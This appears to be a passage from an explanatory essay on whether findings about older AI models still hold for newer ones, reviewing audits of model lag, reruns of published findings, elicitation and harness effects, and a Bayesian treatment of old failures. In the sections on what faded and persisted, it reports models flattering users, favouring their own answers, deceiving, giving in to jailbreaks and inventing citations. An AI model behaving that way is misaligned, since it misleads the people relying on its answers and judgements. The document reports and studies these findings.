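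Even that size depends largely on one pair of models. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, or an unspecified version of ChatGPT that the audit counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the better sibling was GPT-4. The audit's dates for the two models are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, puts the pair just outside the limit and lowers the median to 8.54 points. These were also the free and paid models in ChatGPT in 2023, so many of these researchers may have used the same free product as Mollick's audiences.

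### Conclusions about "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make class-level claims (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The AI that coded the abstracts missed about a quarter of these claims, so they corrected its count using 231 papers they had coded themselves. In most of that sample, the share rose from 42.4% for papers published up to 2024 to 59.9% for later ones.

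Some class-level claims are reasonable, but the audit's coding does not distinguish a conclusion drawn from ten frontier models from one drawn from a single cheap model. A stricter measure counts papers that combine three weaknesses: a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, a bare or poorly described set-up, and a class-level claim with no human performance for comparison. In the four fields where Gringras and Salahshoor expected a human comparison, which exclude coding, 8.9% of papers had all three. The defence is easiest to use against those papers. For the many others with a class-level claim, anyone using it has to check which models the researchers tested and how.

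### Do critics test weaker models?

People who use the defence sometimes imply that sceptics choose models that are likely to fail. If so, papers with negative conclusions should use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered this prediction and tested it on 12,660 papers, controlling for field, year and journal.

The audit did not find that negative papers tested models further behind the frontier than positive papers did. The models in negative papers were an estimated 0.29 points closer to it, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Even if they were 0.20 points further away, that difference would be tiny compared with the typical gap of several points. Negative papers used slightly weaker models in 2024 and in journals, but slightly stronger ones from 2025 onwards and in preprints, which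 researchers post online before peer review. The audit made 14 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two of the differences could easily have arisen by chance. The AI's labelling of conclusions as positive or negative also fell slightly short of the audit's minimum accuracy.

Old models are therefore common throughout the literature, and critics are no more likely to rely on them than anyone else. A defender who discards negative studies because of their models should examine positive studies in the same way, although a success with an old model still shows that AI can do the task. The similar use of old models in positive and negative studies is also weak evidence against the idea that outdated models produce most of the negative findings, but it can't settle the question because tasks and standards for success differed between papers. Gringras and Salahshoor did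 not rerun any of the studies, and they say they do not know which results a frontier model would have changed.

### Age in days

The other three audits measured the age of the tested models, which requires no index of capability. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) covers 1,845 papers published between 2023 and November 2026 that evaluated identifiable general-purpose models. It defines the age of a paper's evidence as the number of days between the release of the newest model it tested and the paper's appearance online. The median was 474 days, nearly 16 months.

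| Year of publication | Median model age (days) | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth (days) | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 365 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 | 654 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 | 996 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to November) | 531 | 1,295 | 97.0% |

A successor here is any later model in the same company's line, even if it does no better at the task in question. The low age in 2023 partly reflects how new chatbots were, since nobody could then have tested a two-year-old ChatGPT. Gabashvili also took nearly all the papers from 2023 and 2024 from existing reviews, and nearly all those from 2026 from new searches. This change does not explain why the median stopped rising, because among papers from the searches alone it was 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026.

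*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the lag between a model's release and a study's publication has kept growing in medicine. It analysed 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and could calculate the lag for about half of them. The mean lag grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

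Some increase in the lag was inevitable, because a model family that gets no more updates becomes one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the mean lag would have grown to 10.92 quarters. By moving to newer models, researchers offset about 56% of that growth. So medical researchers are updating their choices, but too slowly to stop the lag from growing.

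A rising mean is compatible with Gabashvili's flat median, because a few very old models can raise a mean without affecting a median. In the tenth of Gabashvili's papers that tested the oldest models, the age of those models continued to rise rapidly.

The fourth audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), is small but more detailed. It examined 40 publications from the year to July 2026, which were chosen for variety and so cannot be used to estimate how common anything is. The median age of the newest model in each publication was 281 days. For journal articles the median was 395 days and for preprints it was 56, though the newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old.

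Iacono also distinguishes a model's age from a claim's currency, meaning how well the conclusion holds after the technology changes. A ranking of models by accuracy may be out of date after one release, while a finding about how much students trust a chatbot could last much longer, even though both come from the same old model.

### Why age can level off while the gap widens

Gabashvili's median age fell slightly between 2025 and 2026. Among papers published since the start of 2025, Gringras and Salahshoor nevertheless found that the capability gap was growing by 3.04 points a year. These results can both be right, because the gap has two parts:

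gap = (frontier at test − frontier at model's release) + (frontier at model's release − model's score)

The first part is what the frontier has gained since the model came out. It depends on the model's age and on how fast the frontier is moving. If researchers always test 18-month-old models, the first part is 15 points when the frontier gains 10 points a year, and it grows to 21 if progress speeds up to 14 points a year. The second part is how far the model trailed the best one when it came out. It grows if researchers switch from flagship models to small, cheap ones, even if those are just as new.

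The two audits don't show which part was responsible. They also cover different papers. Gabashvili counts days up to publication, while Gringras and Salahshoor estimate the gap on the day of the test. Age and gap both increased over the whole period from 2023 to 2026, so they diverge only in the last two years.

For the "wrong model" defence, the capability gap between the tested model and the frontier matters more than the tested model's age. The objection that a model is 18 months old is weaker if models improved little in those 18 months.

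### What causes the lag?

Peer review, which people often blame for the lag, adds less to it than the time before submission. It is also the cause that the data can best isolate. Gabashvili found usable submission dates for 545 journal articles. The newest model in each manuscript was a median of 299 days old when the journal received it, and publication took a median of 137 more days. Of the articles published after a successor model's release, 80.6% had also reached the journal after that release, so instant peer review would have kept only the remaining fifth from being out of date at publication. Peer review's share of the delay may be slightly larger than these figures suggest, because time lost to rejections by other journals counts as time before submission.

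Gringras and Salahshoor also found a gap of 3.52 points between the tested models and the frontier in 746 dated papers. This gap existed on the day of the test, before any delay from peer review.

Delays before submission are harder to explain, because a study may take a long time to run or the researchers may start with a model that is already old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that rigorous research is out of date mainly because of the models researchers choose, and that they could choose differently. In their data, the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Among studies that named a model, 62% of the trials but only 16% of the preprints had tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

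This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison within current families included only 22 trials, and the method tends to hide the effect of slow research. Bin Tareaf and colleagues count a family as discontinued if it has had no release since the end of 2023. A team that began a trial with an up-to-date ChatGPT in 2023 and published in 2025 would therefore seem to have chosen a discontinued model, when the trial had simply taken two years. They also date each study by the latest release in the family it names, so a slow trial that used the first version of GPT-4 looks more current than it was. Slow trials and the choice of old models are both plausible explanations for the lag, and this analysis cannot separate them.

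Gabashvili found that studies scored by hand tested models that were a median of 314.5 days old at submission or posting, compared with 261 days for studies scored automatically. Hand scoring takes longer, which might explain the gap, but the difference could also be due to chance. Gabashvili could classify only 40% of the papers by scoring method, so the analysis may have missed a moderate effect.

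None of the audits measured cost or access, though both may well matter. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with the frontier limited to models that cost no more than ten times as much as the cheapest, but they lacked the historical prices to do so. They also left out a planned adjustment for researchers' type of institution, which might have shown whether researchers with less access used weaker models.

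The evidence for habit is indirect. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) examined more than 108,000 papers that cited any of 62 models, and counted those that used a model in their research. Use peaked four years after release for models from 2019, two years for those from 2022, and 18 months for those from 2023. So researchers are switching faster, but scientific use of a model still peaks long after better ones have appeared. The analysis left out models whose use was still rising, which may make the recent ones look more short-lived than they are.

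Trišović suggests that scientists need time to discover a model, evaluate it and build it into their work, but notes that the data cannot confirm this. Part of the delay is the time it takes to publish. Scientists can also have good reasons to keep an old model, because a replacement's answers may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Some researchers deliberately test an older model because it is the one that a hospital or the public uses. In these audits, they are indistinguishable from researchers who used whatever was cheapest or most familiar. Telling them apart would require researchers to report when they ran their tests and why they chose that model tier. The VERSIO-AI checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose includes both items.

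## How often do findings about older models still hold for newer ones?

The only way to learn whether a newer model would have changed a study's result is to rerun the test. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reran the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. Queen and Zou concluded that 44% had largely disappeared in current models, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

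### How the reruns worked

Queen and Zou, who work at Stanford University, assembled a panel of 20 models from eight developers. The models came out between July 2024 and September 2026, and the panel included large and small ones, some closed and some with weights that anyone can download. For each finding, they ran the same set-up on the panel and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

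e = fitted effect on 30 September 2026 / effect in the original paper

A relative effect (e) of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was in the paper, and 0 means it has gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if e is a fifth or less. If a paper reported that 55% of a chatbot's citations were fake, the finding would expire once the trend line fell to 11%. A list of 20 references would then still contain about two fakes, which is too many for anyone who needs a reliable list. A stricter threshold might have moved some of the 22 expired findings into the weakened group.

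An expired effect may have reversed. Earlier research found that models preferred abstracts written by AI to abstracts written by people. Queen and Zou count this finding as expired, but their fitted trend now shows a preference for abstracts written by people. Someone using the defence could fairly say that the old result no longer holds, but would be wrong to add that new models are neutral.

Trend lines can hide models that still fail. If the original effect was 50 points and five new models show effects of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40, their average is 8 and e is 0.16 (8/50). The finding has then expired, even though the fifth model is nearly as bad as the original and its users still need the old warning. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some individual models.

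### How long findings last

According to Queen and Zou, most of the findings had stopped holding or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article for the Russian magazine TechInsider, Gubailovsky (2026) adds that the findings date from late 2022 to late 2025 and that the expired ones lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the habit, but their stereotyped descriptions of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

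The 16-month average covers only the 22 findings that have expired, so it doesn't show how long a typical finding lasts. The other 28 have no end date yet, and those from late 2025 have had less than a year to expire. Gubailovsky reports that about 60% of the faults were still noticeable in new models two years after publication. Turner (2026) therefore exaggerated in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, an enthusiastic blog post about the study, by writing that most claims "don't hold up a few months after publication".

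### What faded and what stayed

Most of the expired findings were capability failures, such as miscounting the letters in a word, getting arithmetic wrong in bases other than ten, and missing a fact in the middle of a long document. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One of those six was that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them.

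The weakened findings include some that Queen and Zou describe as structural limits, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to work out that B is A. Models also still invent the names of software packages, favour longer answers when judging other models' work, and give in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety rules), though they do all of this less than they used to.

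The 11 findings that persisted or strengthened mostly concern preferences and judgement. Three effects are now stronger than in the original papers: models that act as judges favour their own answers, models praise whatever the user seems to prefer, and models asked for random numbers pick some far more often than others.

Only three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or strengthened (30%), compared with eight of the other 40 (20%). With so few findings, the difference could easily be due to chance.

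If, as Karpathy argues, companies improve models fastest where a computer can check the answer, that would explain part of the pattern. Models have mostly stopped abandoning correct answers under pressure, which a computer can check for. Undeserved praise has become a bigger problem, and it is much harder to check whether praise was deserved. The argument doesn't explain why the reversal curse has only weakened, since it also involves questions with checkable answers.

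### Invented references

Queen and Zou devote a separate case study to fake citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write brief literature reviews on various topics, and checked whether each cited work existed. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely invented a citation, although some other models still did. Turner reads the results as showing that frontier models invent citations at a rate at or near zero.

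The choice of model affected results even among early chatbots. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, 2024) describes a test in which three models had to find the studies included in 11 published medical reviews. A reference counted as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%.

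The choice of model still mattered in 2026. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the rate of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The higher rate is about as bad as the 2023 figure for GPT-3.5, although the prompts were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Both GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also small models from 2025, older and cheaper than the two that did well in Queen and Zou's study. But people use small models, so anyone who claims that "AI no longer invents references" should say which models they mean, just as someone who claims that "AI invents references" should.

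The rate of invented references also depends on how recent the literature is. *GhostCite* (2026) found that models had invented 27.61% of the references they dated to 2000, but 98.75% of those they dated to 2025. A model cannot remember papers published after its training data ends. Every new release moves that date forward, but newer papers will always follow, so a model without a search tool is likely to keep failing on the latest work.

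*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) even found that the problem had grown by one measure. It compared models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen that came out in 2025 with their 2026 successors, on research-level mathematics and without internet access. The newer models cited far more works. The number of fakes in an answer depends on two things:

fakes per answer = citations per answer × share that are fake

If an old model gives two citations per answer and 30% are fake, while a new model gives ten and 20% are fake, the new model is more accurate, but its average answer contains two fakes instead of 0.6. In the tests, fakes per answer rose in all four pairs of models, and several-fold in three of them, even where the share of fakes did not rise. *ResearchMath-14K* offers the hypothesis that the newer models learned to cite sources while training with search tools and continued to do so when the tools were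 missing. If this is correct, the failure comes partly from the set-up, and restoring the search tool should reduce it.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimated from an audit of 111 million references that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 citations of works that do not exist. Better models may reduce that number in later years, but they won't remove the fake citations that older models have already added to published papers.

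### Do other tests agree?

Other researchers have also found that newer models are less sycophantic. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examined how 60 models respond when a user pushes them, and found that newer generations hold their position better, including among models from the same company. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) measured undesirable traits, including sycophancy towards authority, in older and newer models from four companies. The newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Anthropic's newer model scored lower on seven of eight traits, even though it was from a cheaper tier.

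However, a model that keeps its correct answer when a user expresses doubt may still abandon it when given an argument. In *Who Flips?*, seven frontier models answered a multiple-choice question correctly and then read a coherent argument for a wrong answer. They switched to the wrong answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, depending on the model. Queen and Zou's "expired" verdict on abandoning correct answers therefore shouldn't be applied to every kind of challenge.

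The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse. This fits Queen and Zou's result. But Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models judging stories favoured their own model family only slightly. Checking whether a model favours its family is a looser test than checking whether it favours its own work, so both results could be right.

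A failure can persist across new releases and still be easy to fix, as when models choose random numbers. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, an experiment from November 2026, 40 fresh copies of one Claude model each chose a number from 1 to 100, and all 40 chose 37. When the copies had to avoid each other's choices and could use a command line, they spread out about as well as dice would. A defender would have been right to blame the lack of tools rather than the model's age.

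One rerun with newer models found no improvement. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) checked an AI-written autobiography from 2025 against records of the person's life, then gave two 2026 models the original prompt and template for a sample of 60 days. Every day's account failed verification, as before. The only information about each day was a quotation, so a better model could have declined to invent an account but could not have written a true one. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 text came from ten days of guided conversation, while the newer models each got a single request.

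### Why 44% may not apply to other findings

Queen and Zou chose famous findings, which are not a random sample. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Famous findings probably also stop holding sooner, because developers know about widely cited failures and can train their models to avoid them. A company could, for example, teach a model how many times "r" appears in "strawberry" without making it any better at counting letters. Testers could detect this by asking about unfamiliar words instead of rerunning the original question.

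Striking results attract citations, but some are striking partly by luck and tend to shrink when anyone repeats the test, even on the same model. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should catch some of these cases. An obscure failure that no developer has tried to fix could well last longer than the ones they studied.

Reusing the original prompts can bias a rerun against newer models, which may need different ones. In 2023, Zou and two colleagues reported that GPT-4's success at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months, and VentureBeat described objections to their method. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model had lost any capability. It was responding differently to certain prompts, and testers needed slightly different ones to elicit the ability. Some of the failures that persisted in Queen and Zou's reruns might likewise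 disappear with better prompts.

Sometimes researchers cannot reproduce the old set-up. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) planned to compare eight pairs of older and newer models on their honesty about the limits of their knowledge, but could use only four. One old model was no longer available, the researchers could not switch off reasoning in two new ones, and another did not respond reliably. The newer model did better in all four remaining pairs. If age made no difference, four results in the same direction would occur one time in eight (2 × ½⁴ = 0.125), so this is only weak evidence of improvement.

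It is also hard to tell whether models improve because they are newer or because they are more capable. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, the correlation between capability and release date was 0.92, too high to separate their effects. A trend based on release dates may therefore make a new but cheap model look better than it is.

### What the reruns mean for the defence

The strong version of the old-model defence is that current models no longer have the problem, which would have been right for 22 of the 50 findings by Queen and Zou's standard. The weak version is that the problem is now smaller or gone, which would have been right for 39. Defenders often assert the strong version when they have evidence only for the weak one. Critics make the opposite mistake when they assume that, because a problem still exists, they can quote an old error rate as if it were current.

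The strong version is probably right when the failure is simple and has a checkable answer, and a defender can often confirm this in minutes by asking a current model the same question. It is probably wrong for self-preference or flattering praise, where the newest models may do worse than those in the original study.

A finding can fail to hold for newer models even if it was true of every model tested. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that rankings of models are out of date by the time anyone reads them. He says researchers should look for behaviour that all the tested models share, because it is less likely to be a quirk of one model. That is sensible, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard all invented references, and that finding no longer holds for newer models.

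Turner applied the defence to a paper published in PLOS One in April 2026. The paper concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions, but it tested only GPT-4o. Turner praised the design and objected only to drawing sweeping conclusions from a 2024 model. GPT-4o's main weakness was in identifying and explaining experimental controls, a capability failure of the kind that most often disappears in newer models. This is a good reason to doubt the general conclusion, but Turner did not report how a newer model does on the same questions.

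## What does the failure of an older model tell us about a newer one?

Turner had good reason to doubt the paper on doctoral students, but he was predicting how a newer model would do. Anyone who has an old result and no rerun has to do the same. The old failure should count as evidence in that prediction, though it is weaker evidence than a test of the newer model. How much weaker depends mainly on how often newer models can do tasks that older ones failed.

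### Weighing an old failure

Suppose that an old model failed to find the break clauses in a set of leases, and nobody has yet tried its successor. Let O mean that the old model failed, F that the new one will fail too, and S that it will succeed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, gives the chance of F given O:

P(F | O) = P(O | F) × P(F) / [P(O | F) × P(F) + P(O | S) × P(S)]

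All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Before hearing about the old model, someone thinks that the new one is as likely to fail as to succeed, so P(F) and P(S) are both 0.5. If the new model fails, the old one almost certainly did too, so P(O | F) is 0.95. If the new model succeeds, the old one may still have failed, because models improve, so P(O | S) is 0.6. Then

P(F | O) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61

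The older model's failure raises the probability that the new model will fail from 50% to 61%. This justifies some caution about the new model, but nobody should quote the figure as a test result.

Now suppose the failure comes from a structural limit, meaning something in the way developers build or train all such models. Old and new models will then tend to fail or succeed together. If the new one succeeds, the old one probably did too, so P(O | S) might be only 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.83, so the old failure is strong evidence that the new model will also fail.

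People can reasonably disagree about which number to use. Missing a fact in the middle of a long document could easily have been mistaken for a structural limit, but Queen and Zou count it as an expired failure. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that a failure is structural could use the average of the two numbers, 0.4, and arrive at 0.70.

Several old failures are stronger evidence than one, but often not by much. If three old models failed for unrelated reasons, each failure would multiply the odds that the new model fails by 0.95/0.6, and the probability would rise to 0.80. But three models that learned from similar data and got the same prompt probably failed for the same reason, so the second and third failures add little and the probability stays near 0.61. Failures in models from different companies, with different prompts, would be stronger evidence.

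### Why a success counts for more

Suppose the old model had found the clauses. On the first set of assumptions, the chance of this is 0.05 if the new model fails and 0.4 if it succeeds, so the probability that the new model fails drops from 0.5 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4), or about 0.11. The old model's success therefore changes the prediction by 39 percentage points, while its failure changes it by only 11. The difference comes from the assumption that new versions gain abilities much more often than they lose them.

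The asymmetry has a second reason, which applies even to a single test of a single model. To pass, a model needs the ability, a clear prompt, adequate tools, enough time and a correct grader, and it can fail if any one of these is missing. If a model has the ability and each of the other four conditions independently holds nine times in ten, it will pass only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and about a third of its results will be failures that don't reflect a lack of ability.

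Time is the condition researchers have measured best. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger budgets than usual, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens per attempt increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, raising it from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points. Some failures at the usual budgets therefore happen because the model runs out of time.

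A small budget doesn't explain every failure. Larger budgets added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark whose usual budget is already large, and 0.3 on the health benchmark HealthBench, whose usual budget is small. The gains in mathematics are uncertain, since the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems and results varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submitted answers was right. This overstates the models' practical usefulness, because a user without an answer key can't tell which answer to keep. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points without that feedback.

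A small token budget can also make newer models' lead over older ones look smaller than it is. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than the later models, most of which kept solving more problems as they got more tokens.

Successes can also mislead, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data or been lucky. To rule out luck, McFadyen and colleagues treated a problem as within a model's reach only if the model had solved it in at least two separate attempts. Memorisation is harder to rule out when the answers are public, so a defender who relies on an old success should check whether the answers were public.

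### When the set-up matters as much as the version

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a particular test and what it could do with better prompts, tools and software. It can be as large as the gap between two generations of models.

The clearest case comes from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on which AI agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. On the public leaderboard run by researchers at Princeton University, the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists that model at 42.22% in a harness called CORE-Agent, and the page *Claude Code* lists it at 77.78% in Anthropic's own harness. The older Claude Opus 4.1 also scores 42.22% in Claude Code. Moving Opus 4.5 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code therefore added 35.56 points, the same gain as replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

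The low score for Opus 4.5 came first. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Nicholas Carlini told the leaderboard's team a few days later that he had got much better results with Claude Code, and the team spent three days checking them. The benchmark's page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, says Claude Code's advantage was especially large after people corrected a few grading errors by hand. A critic who cited the original score would have been wrong about Opus 4.5, and no newer model was needed to show it. Anyone who compared that score with the 46.67% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 achieved in Claude Code would even have concluded that Opus 4.5 was the worse model.

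Jason Starace, an independent researcher, measured the effect of the harness more systematically in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). He ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder of the two difficulty levels he used, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop of thinking and acting, and 84% in a harness that split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

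That 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault interrupted. If those runs count as failures, the gap halves to 14 points. The simple harness also had a different browsing tool and no text editor, so part of the gap may come from its tools rather than how it organised the work. The effect was also smaller for GPT-5.5, with 6 points between the best and worst harnesses on the same tasks.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness. On the easier tasks, the gap shrank as Anthropic's models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder tasks, it was 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model gained the most. A more elaborate harness could also make results worse, as when Haiku had to write a full plan before starting and solved only 22.6% of the easier tasks. All the models ran with reasoning switched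 off, so these results don't show how much the harness would matter with reasoning on.

These results complicate comparisons between versions. Iacono quotes OpenAI's scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that a model must fix. Iacono warns that the prompts, tools and harnesses also differed, so the 42-point gap may not all reflect progress between models. Starace cites research by Pimpale and colleagues in which a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 33% on the same benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

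### From 80.8% to 9.9%

Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate how several weaknesses in a study could combine. They start from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved at its highest reasoning setting, averaged over 25 trials. They then apply nine downgrades, such as less reasoning, a lower tier, a worse harness and fewer tools. Each leaves a fraction g of the previous score:

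final score = 80.8% × g₁ × g₂ × … × g₉ ≈ 80.8% × 0.123 ≈ 9.9%

The evidence that a careless study understates AI capability about eightfold is thin. Only the first three fractions (0.90, 0.88 and 0.53) come from measured scores on the benchmark, and together they bring the result down to about 34%. The other six are estimates.

Even the measured steps don't isolate the factors they are named for. The reasoning step also replaces Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, the tier step switches to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the harness step switches to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fourth step, for tools, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same harness, so its number doesn't come from removing a model's tools. Much of the fall is therefore the ordinary difference between old and new models, labelled as something else.

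Multiplying the fractions also assumes that each downgrade removes the same share of the score whatever else has changed. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the factors interact and can compensate for one another. They present the calculation as an illustration, and its endpoint of 9.9% as a stylised figure rather than a measurement. The calculation does correctly show that modest losses compound, since nine steps that each keep 90% of the score would leave 39% of it. But nobody can work out how the frontier model would have performed by multiplying a published score by eight.

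A poor set-up still makes an old failure weaker evidence. If the researchers gave the old model a single bare prompt, it could easily have failed at a task that its successor manages with good tools. Raising P(O | S) from 0.6 to 0.8 to reflect this lowers the result of the first calculation from 0.61 to 0.54, barely above the initial 0.5. This adjustment is only fair if the new model's users will give it a better set-up.

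### What the claim is about

The calculation so far concerns whether a model can do a task. Many findings about AI are about something else, and a newer model may have little bearing on them.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Does a newer model bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A skill | AI can't find the break clause in a lease | Yes, and a rerun can overturn it |
| A structural limit | A model that learns "A is B" can't work out "B is A" | Yes, but it will probably share the limit unless developers have changed the design or training |
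| A bias | Models rate their own answers too highly | Yes, but the bias may have shrunk, stayed the same or grown |
| How people use the tool | Patients leave out symptoms when they ask a chatbot for advice | Only if it changes what people do |
| Harm done by a product in use | A chatbot's advice delayed people's treatment | Not on the harm already done, only on the risk of more |
| An economic effect | Law firms that bought AI tools last year saved no money | Not on last year's result, but it does on forecasts |

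Iacono's proposal to consider a claim's currency leads to similar categories, but Iacono has not tested whether they predict which findings last.

The first two rows fit the pattern in Queen and Zou's reruns, in which structural limits outlasted many failures of skill. Newer models also still have trouble, though less than before, with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, and with instructions spread over several turns of a conversation. Biases changed in different directions. Older models failed to give a proper answer more often in Arabic than in English, but this gap has largely gone. Social biases have weakened but remain, while self-preference has grown. "Newer models are less biased" is therefore too broad to be a useful reply, and a defender should rerun the test for the particular bias.

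Findings about how people use a tool depend partly on the tool, so a newer chatbot that asked about symptoms might change them. As with the Oxford study, only a rerun with members of the public could show whether it did.

"That was an old model" is relevant to whether a product is dangerous today, but not to whether it has already hurt people. If a chatbot told someone with chest pain to wait until Monday, and the delay caused lasting damage, a new release does not repair the damage or settle who is responsible for it. The release may make similar cases rarer, but only for people who get the new model, and a hospital or an app may keep the old one for months.

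Economic claims also differ in how quickly they go out of date. A newer model can't change what a study found firms saved last year, but it can quickly make claims about cost out of date. On CORE-Bench Hard, running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code cost $331.79, while Opus 4.5 in the same harness cost $87.16 and solved nearly twice as much. The harness also affected the cost, since Opus 4.5 cost $168.99 in CORE-Agent. Anyone who had calculated that AI was too expensive for this work would have had to redo the calculation. Whether a business would save money also depends on what its staff do with the time they save, which the leaderboard doesn't measure.

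Some claims about AI can mean several things. "Chatbots are unsafe for medical triage" could mean that they misjudge symptoms, that people ignore their advice or that patients have already come to harm. A defender who shows that a new model judges symptoms correctly has answered only the first claim.

### Does distance from the frontier make a finding wrong?

Some defenders go beyond discounting old failures and treat the use of a model behind the frontier as proof that the finding is mistaken. Finlayson came close to this when he told Axios that a new system may appear that "outperforms your result or invalidates your result". But a newer model's better score invalidates an earlier conclusion only if that conclusion was meant to cover newer models.

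The view is most plausible when researchers test a skill on a model two generations behind the frontier and conclude that "AI" lacks it. A reader who doubts that conclusion will often be right, as Queen and Zou's rate of expired findings suggests. But many old findings have held up. Gringras and Salahshoor, who measured how far tested models were behind the frontier, write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They advise readers not to use their measure to predict how a model would do on a particular task. One reason is that the underlying index describes general capability, and Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can score low on it while being very good in its own field.

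The age gap between models also matters more for some tasks than for others. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models brought more problems within reach on all six benchmarks they analysed. The effect was largest for FrontierMath and a set of hacking challenges, and small for SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, newer models were not clearly more consistent at tasks already within reach. A one-year gap could therefore be a serious objection to a finding about mathematics but a minor one to a finding about health advice. Iacono points out that even a 20-day-old benchmark result may be misleading if the researchers did not report their harness, while a 500-day-old study may still be the best authority on the system it tested.

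The formula shows the main error in the argument. As the old model falls further behind, it becomes more likely to have failed even if the new one can succeed, so P(O | S) rises towards 0.95. At 0.95, the old model's failure is equally likely whether or not the new one can succeed, and the probability that the new model fails is 0.5, where it began. The old failure is then no evidence either way, and a larger gap between the models cannot turn it into evidence that the new one succeeds.

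A defender who expects success therefore needs some other reason, such as the new model's results on similar documents. Those results might justify starting with a 0.2 chance of failure instead of 0.5. With the original value of 0.6 for P(O | S), the older model's failure would raise that chance to 0.28. The defender would still be right to expect the new model to find the clauses, but should be a little less confident than before reading the study.

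## What happened when disputed findings were tested again?

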